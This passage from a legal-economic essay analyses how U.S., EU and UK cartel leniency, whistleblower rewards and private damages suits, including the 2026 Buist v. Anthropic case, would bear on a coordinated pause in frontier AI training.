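A report can also weaken the reporting company's competitors, who may face fines and have executives in prison. In a 2001 model by Ellis and Wilson, which Spagnolo describes, this gives companies a reason to report before any inquiry opens. Because companies foresee the danger of being reported, some never form a cartel. The cartels that do form are more stable, because every member expects any cheating to lead to a report. According to Spagnolo, these are also the cartels that do the most harm.

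Suppose an investigation of its rival raises the reporting lab's later earnings from 6 a year to 7. The increase is worth 9 in total and lowers the net cost of reporting from 20 to 11. Google would now gain by reporting a cheat, since staying silent would cost it 12. But OpenAI could use the same advantage. If it left the pause and reported first, it would get 30 + 63 − 20 = 73, more than the 68 from staying. Harm to rivals therefore supports the pause only if the loyal lab can benefit from it and the cheat can't, perhaps because the cheat is ineligible for leniency.

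Spagnolo questions Ellis and Wilson's choice to model undercutting the cartel and reporting it as separate ways to defect, since a company would usually do best to do both at once. It isn't clear how many of their results would still hold if the model let companies do both.

### Lower penalties and the decision to join

Leniency can also encourage a lab to join a pause, because it lowers the penalty the lab expects to pay. Motta and Polo found this effect in cartels that plan to confess if investigated. In *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer similarly argue that, for misconduct by a single company, a discount large enough to make the company confess also raises the profit it expects from the offense.

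When only one company can get immunity, the effect weakens as the cartel grows, because each member has a smaller chance of being first to report. In the earlier case, a year alone in front is worth 16, and a successful inquiry, which the labs can see coming, ends the pause for good. With two labs, joining is worth 65.5 if both pay the full penalty and about 77 if the first to report escapes it. Staying out and training while the others pause for a year is worth 70, so two labs would join only with leniency. Under leniency, joining is worth 71 with four labs but just below 70 with five, so with five the pause never starts.

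Motta and Polo's result also requires leniency to remain available after an inquiry opens. If leniency ended then, no company would join a cartel that it expected to collapse through confessions the next year, because it would do better to cheat immediately. Type B leniency meets this condition, but its uncertain protection for executives makes a plan to confess riskier than it is in the model.

Chen and Rey studied when it becomes attractive for two companies to report their cartel every year and then restart it. If the first to report gets full immunity, each company pays half the fine on average. That is cheaper than keeping quiet only if the yearly chance of conviction is above 50%. If the chance is 5%, regular confession becomes cheaper than silence only if the authority adds a reward worth more than 90% of the fine. By this standard, immunity alone is not generous enough to help a pause.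 The labs would also have to restart the pause after confessing to it, which is hard to imagine with prosecutors watching.

Excluding repeat offenders from leniency can backfire. In Chen and Rey's model, two companies can report their cartel once and then collude again, knowing that neither can gain by reporting a second time. The exclusion does less damage if the authority can keep convicted companies from colluding for a while.

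Overall, leniency still seems to discourage cartels. Harrington (2012) acknowledged that some effects make collusion easier but thought that fewer cartels generally form under a leniency program. In the published version of their paper, Motta and Polo likewise concluded that better enforcement outweighs the encouragement to collude if the authority chooses its policy well.

### Leaving openly without reporting

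A lab that wants to leave a pause can tell the others that it will resume training. Under American conspiracy law, this can reduce its liability if the lab does enough to count as withdrawing.

The leading case on withdrawal from a price-fixing conspiracy is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Company* (1978), about makers of wallboard. The trial judge had told the jury that a company could withdraw only by either notifying every other member or going to the authorities. The Supreme Court thought this too narrow and held that a jury could consider any affirmative act inconsistent with the conspiracy's purpose, if the company had communicated it in a way reasonably likely to reach the other members. A trial judge in a later bid-rigging case relied on *Gypsum* to let the defendants show that they had gone back to bidding competitively.

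To withdraw from a conspiracy, a member must do more than quietly stop taking part. A U.S. Department of Justice brief quotes an appeals court's rule that the member must either make "a clean breast to the authorities" or tell its partners that it has left. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the defendant has to prove withdrawal. Smith had been in prison during the last years of a drug conspiracy, but the jury did not accept that as proof. vLex's *Lesson From Smith* applies the same requirement of an affirmative act to antitrust conspiracies.

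A lab could probably withdraw from the conspiracy by announcing that it would resume training on March 1 and then doing so. Training in secret would not count as withdrawal, because the lab would be trying to hide it from the others. The lab would still be a member of the conspiracy while breaking its rules.

A lab that withdraws is no longer liable for what the other labs do afterwards, and the limitations period starts to run. If it left in March 2027, prosecutors would generally have until March 2032 to charge it, even if the others kept pausing until 2030. A lab that instead trained in secret until the pause ended in 2030 could face charges until 2035. A lab that proves it withdrew before the limitations period has a complete defense, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains.

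But withdrawal does not excuse the lab's earlier participation, because the agreement is itself the offense. Prosecutors can still charge the lab within the five-year limitations period, customers can sue over the time it took part, and any remaining lab can report it. If one receives leniency, the lab that left honestly is in much the same position as one that cheated.

The lab could apply for leniency after withdrawing, but its withdrawal notice might count against it. If the notice said that the lab's lawyers now considered the pause illegal, it would show when they had discovered the offense, and the Division would ask why they had written to the other labs before reporting it. A notice that gave only the date training would resume would reveal less. Either way, the remaining labs would learn that the lab no longer had a reason to protect the pause, and they might decide to report first.

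## Immunity for executives and rewards for employees

The models in the last two sections treat each lab as a single decision-maker. In practice, individuals decide whether a company reports, and some of them could go to prison. A convicted individual faces a maximum of ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company might make up for the fine through higher pay, but the individual would still have to serve any prison sentence.

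The Antitrust Division typically seeks prison for the people it convicts. The Department of Justice calls individual sanctions, including prison, "the single most effective deterrent" to antitrust offenses. Aubert and colleagues cite two Division officials who thought fear of prison was a major reason the 1993 leniency program succeeded.

Actual sentences are much shorter than ten years. In 2013 a judge gave Frank Peake, a former shipping executive, five years, the longest antitrust sentence up to then. Juries also acquit, even in ordinary price-fixing cases. In the investigation of chicken producers, Tyson received leniency and Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty and paid $107 million, as Krotoski and Sidhu (2025) recount in *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*. Prosecutors tried ten industry executives. Two juries deadlocked, a third acquitted the five who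 were still on trial, and none of the ten went to prison. An executive who had negotiated an AI pause would probably have even better odds because the law is so unsettled, but that might not reassure them much.

### Whom the company's immunity covers

Type A leniency protects current directors, officers and employees who admit their part and cooperate. The rule excluding cartel leaders and originators applies to the company, so under the published text even an executive who personally thought up the cartel can be protected.

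Under Type B, staff have no such guarantee. To be considered for protection, they have to confess with "candor and completeness", and their cooperation must advance the investigation. The Division used to protect Type B executives routinely, according to the National Law Review, but a revision of its FAQs allowed it to exclude those it considered "highly culpable", a term it left undefined. In an AI pause, the most culpable people would presumably be those who had negotiated it, and they might also decide whether the lab should apply. A Type B application could save the shareholders a large fine but send the chief executive to prison, who might therefore prefer to stay silent and risk being caught.

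Former staff get no automatic protection under either type and need a separate agreement with prosecutors. This could matter a lot in AI, where people often move between labs. Someone who helped arrange a pause at Google and then joined Anthropic would count as a former employee if Google applied for leniency. A lab that fired the responsible executive before applying might also lose its best witness.

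Executives at companies that report too late have less protection. Outside the leniency program, the Division protects individuals in a settlement with their company only in extraordinary circumstances, and the Division's head must approve this in writing. A lab that reported too late could settle its own case by paying a fine, and prosecutors could still charge its executives.

### A second race inside one lab

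The Division also grants leniency to executives and other individuals who report their own part in a cartel before it has begun an investigation, and they don't have to wait for their company to apply. The conditions are similar to those for Type A, but fewer. The Division must not have heard about the cartel from any other source, and the applicant must confess fully, cooperate and meet the same tests on coercion and leadership.

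The published conditions for individuals do not include prompt reporting. A lab whose board has known about a pause for eight months is probably too late to qualify for leniency, but one of its vice presidents could still qualify. A chief executive who proposed the pause would probably be ineligible as an individual and would need the company to apply.

Individuals and companies compete for a single grant of leniency, as King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) notes, so an executive who reports first can leave the company without immunity. According to the book chapter *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, the program "intentionally creates potential friction" between companies and their culpable employees.

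Suppose a lab has secretly agreed with its rivals to cap computing power, and its vice president for research negotiated the deal. No investigation has begun. If nobody reports, there is a 10% chance that prosecutors eventually convict both the lab and the vice president. As in the earlier examples, the lab's penalty would be 64, and reporting would cost it 20. The vice president would get two years in prison.

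Staying silent costs the lab 6.4 on average, so its shareholders do better if nobody reports. But the vice president then faces an average of about ten weeks in prison. Reporting without the lab could remove that risk, though it would probably end the vice president's career there.

Now suppose the head of infrastructure also helped arrange the cap, and there is a 30% chance that he or she will report it to the Division. If a report makes conviction certain, the vice president's risk rises from 10% to 37%, or about nine months in prison on average. The lab's average loss rises to 23.7, more than the 20 it would lose by reporting, so the shareholders now want the lab to report too. If the lab gets Type A leniency, both executives avoid prosecution as long as they cooperate.

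On these invented figures, the lab should report once it thinks the chance that an insider will report is above about 24%. The argument's third premise, that each lab fears another will report first, is therefore a little too narrow, because a lab that trusted its rivals completely could still report if it did not trust its own staff.

### Paying whistleblowers

Since July 2025, employees have also been able to earn money by reporting. The Justice Department set up the Whistleblower Rewards Program with the US Postal Service, which already had authority to pay for information about violations of the postal laws. This let the program start without new legislation, but it means each case needs some link to the mail.

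To earn a reward, a whistleblower must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million. The reward is normally 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, so a $100 million fine would bring $15 million to $30 million. Several whistleblowers can share a reward, but their combined share cannot exceed 30 percent. People who took part in the offense can qualify unless they coerced others or were clearly the leader or originator. Whistleblowers can first approach the Division anonymously through a lawyer.

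The information must be new to the Division, even if the Division already knows about the cartel. An employee could qualify in the middle of an investigation by explaining coded messages or naming another participant, according to a King & Spalding analysis whose author helped launch the program as a Division official. An employee who receives a personal subpoena before reporting does not qualify. An employee whose employer already has a leniency marker probably does not either, because cooperation is then part of the employer's application. If an employee reports internally first and goes to the Division within 120 days, the Division counts the date of the internal report when it sets the reward.

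The Division announced its first reward on January 29, 2026, and does not appear to have announced another. It paid $1 million to someone whose information led to charges against EBLOCK, an online auction company for used vehicles. EBLOCK had bought a competitor whose staff were rigging bids, and did not immediately stop them. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The reward was about 30 percent of the fine, at the top of the range. Omeed Assefi had spoken of "a frenzy of people coming forward" even before the payout, according to Mondaq's *New DOJ Whistleblower Rewards Program Announces First Payment* (2026).

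When the program began, a National Law Review article suggested that the postal link might limit rewards to a narrow set of cases. In the EBLOCK case, the conspirators had mailed some documents, which was enough, and King & Spalding now considers the link no real barrier. The firm may be right, but EBLOCK settled, so the case did not test how little mail is enough. AI labs could easily negotiate a pause without using the mail. A mailed contract or the Postal Service's own purchases of AI services might supply the link, but both are guesses.

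Companies' lawyers worry that rewards undercut corporate leniency. Krotoski and Sidhu point out that an employee's tip may let the Division start an investigation before the company has asked for a marker, and the company can then lose its chance at leniency. They also expect staff to bypass internal hotlines, and cite a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY in which more than half of employees doubted that their company would address misconduct they reported.

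King & Spalding expects the opposite effect on companies' decisions. If a company's marker ends its employees' chance of a reward, the company has one more reason to apply quickly. Both effects could be real, since a company that still has time may hurry, while one that suspects an employee has already talked may see little point in confessing. Even if a tip leaves Type B available, the executives lose their automatic protection and may be less willing to let the company apply. One small award is not enough to show which effect is stronger.

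### Protection from retaliation

Until 2020, an employee who reported a cartel had no specific federal protection against being fired for it. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, which Congress passed that December, forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass someone for reporting a criminal antitrust violation. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reproduces the text in *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (CAARA)*.

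The Act covers contractors and agents as well as employees. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a supervisor or internal investigator, and need only reasonably believe that a violation took place. The Act does not cover anyone who "planned and initiated" the violation, so a research manager who merely went along with a pause could qualify, but the person who devised and started it could not.

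An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can usually sue in federal court. An employee who wins is entitled to their job back, lost pay with interest, legal costs and whatever else is necessary to make them whole. At an AI lab, this compensation might have to include stock worth far more than the salary.

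The protection has two gaps that could matter for a pause. The Act excludes violations that are only civil, so an employee would presumably need a reasonable belief that the pause was a crime, and antitrust lawyers might disagree about whether it was. The Act also does not cover reports to journalists, so an employee who went to a newspaper instead of the Justice Department would have to rely on some other law.

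### Why economists might pay employees

Aubert and colleagues argued for rewards twenty years before the Division offered any. They reasoned that a cartel needs every employee who knows about it to stay silent. If the authority offers a bounty, the company has to make silence worth at least as much to each of them. The authority pays only the first informant, but the company cannot know who that would be, so it has to pay them all.

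In the earlier example, the lab that values the pause at an extra 1 a year stayed because staying was worth 78 to it, compared with 66.8 for leaving quietly and 70 for leaving and reporting. Suppose each unit is $1 billion and 1,000 employees know about the agreement. If each needs $800,000 a year to keep quiet, the lab pays $0.8 billion a year, worth $8 billion over time. Staying is then worth only 70, the same as reporting, and any higher bounty ends the pause.

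Without corporate leniency, the bounty would have to be larger. A lab that quietly left the agreement would still have to pay its staff for their silence that year, so it would leave only once that silence cost about $1.24 million per employee a year. With leniency, the lab can stop paying by reporting the agreement. Aubert and colleagues found that this makes bounties and corporate leniency more effective in combination. If employees never leave the lab, a bounty alone does not affect whether the lab stays in the agreement or quietly leaves it, because the lab owes them the same total either way.

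Openly paying witnesses to keep quiet would probably be another crime, but a lab can buy loyalty with ordinary bonuses and stock. It can also limit how many people know. If only 50 employees knew, the lab could afford to pay each of them $16 million a year before reporting became the better option.

Bounties might lead companies to keep informed employees in the same jobs for too long, or to hide information that others need for their work. Aubert and colleagues accept this possibility, but see such effects as partly useful because they make collusion more expensive. They would bar lawyers and compliance officers from collecting bounties, since companies could not otherwise get candid advice. Voters may also dislike seeing the government make a guilty employee rich.

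A more serious objection is that bounties could discourage useful cooperation that leaves evidence similar to a cartel's. In the earlier example of joint safety testing, a lab had no reason to make a false report because it would lose the later benefits of the testing, but an employee would lose much less. If there were a 20% chance that prosecutors and a court would mistake the testing for a cartel and impose a $100 million fine, a false report would be worth an average of at least $3 million to the employee. Labs that expected such reports might test less together.

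### What staff at an AI lab might do

No employee has yet had to decide whether to report an AI pause, so what follows is inference. Many engineers would notice that a large training run had stopped, but an employee would have something to report only after learning that the lab had stopped because a competitor promised to stop too. The executives and lawyers who negotiated the agreement would know this, as would the board and probably the engineers who checked the other labs' chips.

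A reward of $15 million would tempt some employees. It would be life-changing for most engineers, although a few senior researchers already earn that much. Employees who had quarreled with management, or who thought the pause was a way to protect profits, would have another motive. Executives who had signed something might be more interested in immunity than in money.

But the reward depends on a criminal fine. If prosecutors left the pause to civil courts, the employee would probably have risked a career without receiving a reward. Payment can also take years. EBLOCK's bid-rigging ended in February 2022, almost four years before the award. And AI research is a small field, so the person who ended a pause might have trouble finding another job, even if the law prohibited retaliation.

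Announcing a pause would probably rule out individual leniency, just as it would rule out Type A leniency for companies, but an employee could still earn a reward for reporting unpublished details. A public pause would be safer than a secret one mainly because prosecutors would be less likely to bring the criminal case that rewards depend on.

Many employees would also want the pause to last. Someone who signed the July statement because they feared a race could end in catastrophe will not readily restart that race for money. Aubert and colleagues' model leaves out such convictions, so it probably overstates what a lab would have to pay for silence. Still, signing a public statement is much easier than refusing $15 million. Some signers might also object to a secret deal between companies because they wanted governments involved.

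Concern about safety could even lead an employee to report misconduct, such as their lab secretly training in breach of the pause. But the Antitrust Division would be an odd place to take that complaint, since it would treat the pause as the offense and the cheating as a return to competition. An employee who wanted the pause to survive would more likely tell the outside evaluators or the other labs, and the anti-retaliation law would not cover a disclosure to either.

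A single report can expose a secret agreement, so the number of employees who know about it matters more than the average employee's views. If 500 people know and each has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 20 people, the chance is about 4%. A lab could protect the agreement by telling very few of its staff, but it would then have fewer people to check whether the other labs were complying.

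## Private damages and the company that reports

Customers can still sue a lab that reports a pause. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but it can't waive other people's claims, and a company's confession to a cartel makes those claims easier to prove. In the earlier examples, the total burden of reporting, including compensation, was 20, and in one of them a burden of only 5 reversed the lab's decision. Damages are probably the largest part of that burden and the hardest to predict.

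### What a cartel's customers can collect

Customers can sue cartel members for three times their losses under the Clayton Act of 1914, and those who win also recover their legal fees. Under joint and several liability, each member is liable for the whole amount, including the losses of customers who bought from its rivals. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a member that pays more than its share can't make the others reimburse it.

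Suppose four cement makers of equal size form a cartel, and each overcharges its customers by 10. The customers lose 40 in total, which courts triple to 120 in damages. They can collect all 120 from one cement maker, although its own sales caused a loss of only 10. Courts subtract settlements from the tripled amount, so if three cement makers settle for 15 each, the fourth can still owe 75.

Dow Chemical ended up in the fourth company's position in a case about urethanes, chemicals used in foam for mattresses and car seats. Other manufacturers settled for about $139 million in total, but Dow went to trial. In 2013 a jury put the customers' loss at $400 million. After tripling that and subtracting the settlements, the judge ordered Dow to pay $1.06 billion, and Dow settled in 2016 for $835 million. The Justice Department had closed its investigation of the industry without charging anyone.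 An AI lab could likewise owe its customers a very large sum for a pause that prosecutors never treated as a crime.

### The 2004 Act

Until 2004, a company with leniency was as exposed to private suits as any other member of its cartel. Congress changed this with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, which reduced the damages that a successful leniency applicant owes, provided it helps the cartel's victims with their lawsuit. The Act also raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million and the maximum prison sentence from three years to their present levels. The damages provisions were originally temporary, but Congress made them permanent in 2020.

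An applicant that qualifies pays only single damages, and only on its own sales. In the cement example it pays 10.

| Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| One company left to pay everything | 120 |
| Each company, if all four share the bill equally | 30 |
| The successful applicant | 10 |
| The other three together, after the applicant has paid | 110 |
| Each of those three, if they share equally | About 37 |

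The Act doesn't reduce what the other members owe. They also become easier to sue, because customers can use a guilty plea or a conviction after trial as evidence that the company broke the law. The first company to report may pay 10 and the next about 37, so the Act gives each member one more reason to fear that another will report first.

The reduction is most valuable to small companies. A small lab whose own sales caused 2 of the 40 in losses would pay 2 as the applicant, but could otherwise owe up to 120. A lab whose customers suffered 28 of the loss would still pay 28. OpenAI probably has the most paying consumers, so it would gain proportionately less from the Act than a smaller rival.

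### Whether the applicant has cooperated enough

To get the reduction, the applicant must give the plaintiffs a full account of the relevant facts it knows and hand over its documents, wherever they are. It must also use its best efforts to make its cooperating employees available for interviews and testimony. The judge in the civil case decides whether this cooperation was satisfactory. Since 2010 the Act has expressly required judges to consider whether the cooperation was timely, but the Act sets no deadline.

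In 2009, buyers of LCD panels asked a federal judge in California to order an unidentified leniency applicant to come forward or lose its reduction in damages. The judge refused because the Act does not let courts compel cooperation, and left the question of the reduction for later in the case. In 2013, another California judge ruled that a maker of replacement car lights had not earned the reduction, partly because its help had come too late. A company can therefore keep its immunity from prosecution and still owe treble damages.

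Courts have rarely ruled on whether an applicant's cooperation was adequate, because most applicants settle, so lawyers can't be very confident about what a judge will consider enough. The plaintiffs' opinion of the applicant's help also matters, and they have a reason to say they want more, but prosecutors may want the applicant to keep quiet while they investigate. If there is a 20% chance that the judge finds the cooperation inadequate, and the applicant would then pay its equal share, 30, instead of 10, its average bill rises from 10 to 14.

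Lawyers also have reason to doubt that the reduction is worth much, because few companies pay treble damages. The economist John Connor and the law professor Robert Lande studied 71 American cartel cases and estimated that in half of them the victims recovered 37 percent or less of their actual loss. At that rate, a cement maker that never reported would settle for 3.7, well below the applicant's maximum of 10 under the Act. An applicant can also settle for less than the maximum, but it has already admitted the offense and can't threaten to win at trial.

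In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, compared the six years before the Act with the six years after it. It found little change in the number of successful leniency applications, but nearly twice as many revealed cartels that the Antitrust Division had not known about. The longer prison sentences in the same Act may explain that increase more than the reduction in damages does. Defense lawyers told the auditors that prison and fines mattered most to their clients, and that the reduction had only a slight effect.

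### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the slowdown talks. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

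The plaintiffs make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They allege that Amodei's essay of September 12 was the offer and that the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis were the acceptance. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) lists the passages they rely on, including Amodei's suggestion that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" and Altman's remark two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

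The plaintiffs also allege that the companies coordinated in private. They cite a working group of company representatives that they say has met regularly since July, and Lehane's remarks in September about joint safety work. But they have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. As Stan reports, all their facts come from executives' public statements or the press. The plaintiffs treat talk of an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

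Amodei's phrase about commercial advantage helps the plaintiffs, because a company that slows down alone sacrifices commercial advantage, and an agreement would be meant to avoid that. The allegations about July are weaker. In their statement that month, the employees did mention "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, but they asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government. In a 2015 case about musical instruments, the federal appeals court that covers California held that attending trade association meetings is not enough to suggest an illegal agreement, so the plaintiffs will need some basis for saying what the working group agreed to.

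The plaintiffs object to the companies' "collective restraint", according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026). They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. At least some members of Congress seem unlikely to support an exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

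The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. An injunction could end a joint pause even if no lab applied for leniency.

By October 3 the companies had received the complaint but had not responded in court. Levine gives the deadline to respond as October 14 for OpenAI and October 15 for the others, with a first case conference on December 23. The court had not certified a class, so the case was still formally a claim by four people. Their subscriptions are worth very little, but a certified class could include many millions of people.

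### Pricing the loss from a later model

Economists have standard ways to estimate what a cement cartel cost its customers. They compare prices during the cartel with prices before and after it, or with prices in a region the cartel didn't reach, and multiply the difference by the amount sold. In *Buist*, the monthly price may not have changed. The plaintiffs instead claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that the same fee now buys fewer improvements.

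To estimate the loss, an expert would need to know when each model would have appeared without the agreement, how much better it would have been, and what that improvement was worth to subscribers. Suppose a pause delays a new model by six months for 50 million subscribers. If the improvement was worth an average of $4 a month to each subscriber, the total loss is $1.2 billion, or $3.6 billion after tripling. If it was worth 40 cents a month, the tripled figure is $360 million. A programmer might value the improvement at far more than $4 a month, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might not notice it.

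Such differences also make it harder to certify a class, since the plaintiffs would have to show that a common method can measure the loss across all subscribers. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class of cable customers because their damages model did not isolate the harm attributable to the one theory of liability still in the case. An expert in *Buist* would have to leave out any delay that a lab had chosen independently. Anthropic seems to have made such a choice when it postponed its next pretraining run. The labs could also argue that some of the extra time made the models safer and so more valuable.

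Developers outside the alleged agreement might serve as a comparison, much as an unaffected region does in a cement case. If they kept improving at the old rate while the four defendants slowed down, the plaintiffs could measure the difference. But those developers may have less computing power, or they may copy the leaders' methods, in which case the leaders' slowdown would slow them too.

The plaintiffs concede that the effect on released products has not yet appeared, because development takes months and they date the agreement to September. That is a serious problem for a damages claim but less of one for an injunction, which can prevent future harm. If the plaintiffs proved some loss, uncertainty about the exact amount would hurt them less. The Supreme Court held in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946) that a jury may then make a reasonable estimate, since a wrongdoer should not benefit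 from uncertainty it created.

A lab considering whether to report can't tell how much it would owe in single damages on its own sales if it reported, or how much it might owe if it stayed silent.

### What a pending suit adds to the decision

A promise to reduce a lab's damages is worth more when the lab is more likely to have to pay them. It is worth little if nobody knows about the agreement, and more once customers have sued.

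Suppose four labs of equal size face a suit like the one in the cement example. If the plaintiffs win and the labs share the bill equally, each pays 30. A lab that reports pays 10 almost for certain, because it has already confessed. Considering damages alone, it should report only if it thinks the plaintiffs would otherwise have more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If it feared having to pay the whole 120 itself, a chance of about 8% would be enough. The 20% risk that a judge finds its cooperation inadequate raises the one-in-three threshold to about 47%.

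On the evidence described so far, the *Buist* plaintiffs' chances seem below one in three, so the suit alone probably gives no defendant a reason to confess. That could change if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal messages and question executives under oath. A lab that had made a private promise about pace would have to expect them to find it, and would have to expect the other labs to reason the same way.

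The reduction is available only for conduct covered by a leniency agreement, so the lab needs a criminal offense to report. Larger potential civil damages give the lab more reason to seek leniency but don't make leniency easier to get. If the court in *Buist* found an agreement but prosecutors saw only a civil violation, the labs would owe treble damages and could not reduce them under the 2004 Act.

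A lab in that position could still settle with the plaintiffs. Lawyers call the first settlement in a cartel case an icebreaker, and plaintiffs often accept a low payment in return for documents and testimony against the remaining defendants. Because those defendants stay liable for the rest of the damages, each has some reason to settle before the others. This is a weaker version of the race for leniency, since any number of companies can settle and settling keeps nobody out of prison, but it doesn't require a crime. A settlement could also break up a pause if the plaintiffs insisted that the lab stop coordinating with its rivals.

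## Leniency abroad and three European cases about technical cooperation

The largest AI labs sell the same models in most of the world, so a pause agreed in San Francisco would also delay new models in Paris and Seoul. Leniency from American authorities doesn't protect a lab from fines in France or South Korea. Dozens of other jurisdictions punish cartels and offer leniency. The European Union's program probably matters most for a pause, because the EU is a huge market and has already fined companies for agreeing to hold back a technology.

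### The European Commission's terms

Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint limit on training fits that wording much better than it fits the American list of price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but it can't send anyone to prison. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, which would put its maximum fine at about $35 billion. The actual fine would probably be much lower, because the Commission starts its calculation from a company's European sales of the affected product.

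The European Commission has offered leniency since 1996, according to its *Leniency* page. The first company to report gets full immunity if its evidence allows the Commission to carry out targeted inspections, or to prove an infringement that it could not already prove. The program applies to secret cartels, but the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022) define "secret" broadly enough to include agreements with some elements unknown to the public, customers or suppliers. The FAQs also list coordination to restrict technical development among the conduct for which the Commission has granted leniency.

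The argument's first premise, that a pause is an offense leniency covers, is therefore easier to satisfy in Europe than in the United States. The Commission's leniency program doesn't require a crime, and labs that announced a pause but hid how they monitored one another could still have something to report. Only a completely public pause would clearly fall outside the program.

The European Commission's program also lacks some of the American obstacles. It doesn't require a company to report promptly after discovering the infringement, so a lab whose board had known about a pause for eight months could still apply. It doesn't exclude the company that proposed the infringement either, so Anthropic would be eligible even if every other lab blamed it for the idea. The Commission does deny immunity to a company that coerced others to join the infringement or remain in it, but as of 2022 it had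 never rejected an applicant for that reason.

An applicant must end its involvement in the cartel immediately after applying, unless the Commission wants it to appear to continue until the inspections. This requirement supports the fourth premise, that a report ends the pause. The applicant must also hide its application from the other members. By 2022, the Commission had withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the Italian tobacco processor Deltafina, which had told the other members about its application before the inspections. A lab that warned its partners out of a sense of obligation would also risk losing its immunity.

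A lab that doesn't know whether its pause is illegal can have a lawyer ask the Commission without naming the company or even the industry. The lawyer can then make a hypothetical application, which describes the evidence without identifying the client but has to name the industry. There are so few frontier labs that naming the industry would nearly identify the pause's members. The Commission also grants markers, usually for a month.

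Later applicants can get smaller fines if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. The first of them gets 30 to 50 percent off, the next 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent. A company facing a €100 million fine would pay between €50 million and €70 million if it qualified for the first of these reductions. A company that comes second therefore faces a lighter penalty in Europe than in the United States, where it also gets a criminal conviction, so the incentive to report first should be somewhat weaker. If the company with immunity later loses it, the other applicants do not move up in rank.

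The European Commission can also fine a "facilitator", a company that actively helps a cartel without selling the product itself, and facilitators can apply for leniency too. If a pause were illegal and the outside evaluators who checked it knew enough about its purpose, they could face fines. Each lab would then have to worry that the evaluators, as well as the other labs, might report it.

### Damages in Europe

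A 2014 EU directive limits what a company with immunity owes the cartel's victims. European courts normally award actual losses without tripling them, but each cartel member can be liable for the losses of all the members' customers. A company with immunity usually owes only its own direct and indirect customers. It has to compensate other victims only if they can't recover their losses from the other members.

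In the earlier cement example, four companies each overcharged their own customers by 10. Under the European rules, the company that reported would usually owe 10, and any of the others could owe 40. The American figures were 10 and 120. The European limit saves the applicant less, but the applicant doesn't have to convince a judge that it gave the plaintiffs enough help. Courts also can't order anyone to disclose the applicant's leniency statement.

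Victims still benefit from the report, because a Commission decision is binding proof of the infringement in national courts. In 2022 the Commission was considering shielding immunity applicants from these follow-on claims, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022).

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers three types of leniency. The terms below are from the policy it applied in the 2025 vehicle recycling case.

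| | When the company reports | What the company gets | Protection for individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | First, before an investigation | Full immunity from fines | Guaranteed for current and former staff who cooperate |
| Type B | First, after an investigation has begun | Immunity or a reduction, at the CMA's discretion | At the CMA's discretion |
| Type C | Later | A reduction of up to 50 percent | At the CMA's discretion, for particular people |

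The UK's Type A and Type B leniency resemble the American types of the same name, but the British guarantee also covers former staff. It also protects directors from disqualification, which can bar them from running companies for up to 15 years.

Individuals need this protection because the UK's criminal cartel offense carries up to five years in prison. It covers agreements to limit production or supply, so a pause might qualify. But there is no offense if customers would learn the relevant details before they buy, or if the companies publish them in an official gazette before the agreement takes effect. Individuals also have a defense if they took reasonable steps beforehand to disclose the agreement to lawyers for advice. Executives who announced a pause and consulted their lawyers would therefore have little to fear from British prosecutors, although the CMA could still fine their companies.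 Employees would have a smaller incentive to report than in the United States, since the CMA offers informants at most £250,000, according to its *Car industry settles competition law case*.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and China

Canada's Competition Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, for competitors to agree to limit the production or supply of a product. A bare pause might therefore be easier to charge there than in the United States. The Competition Bureau investigates and recommends immunity, but federal prosecutors decide whether to grant it.

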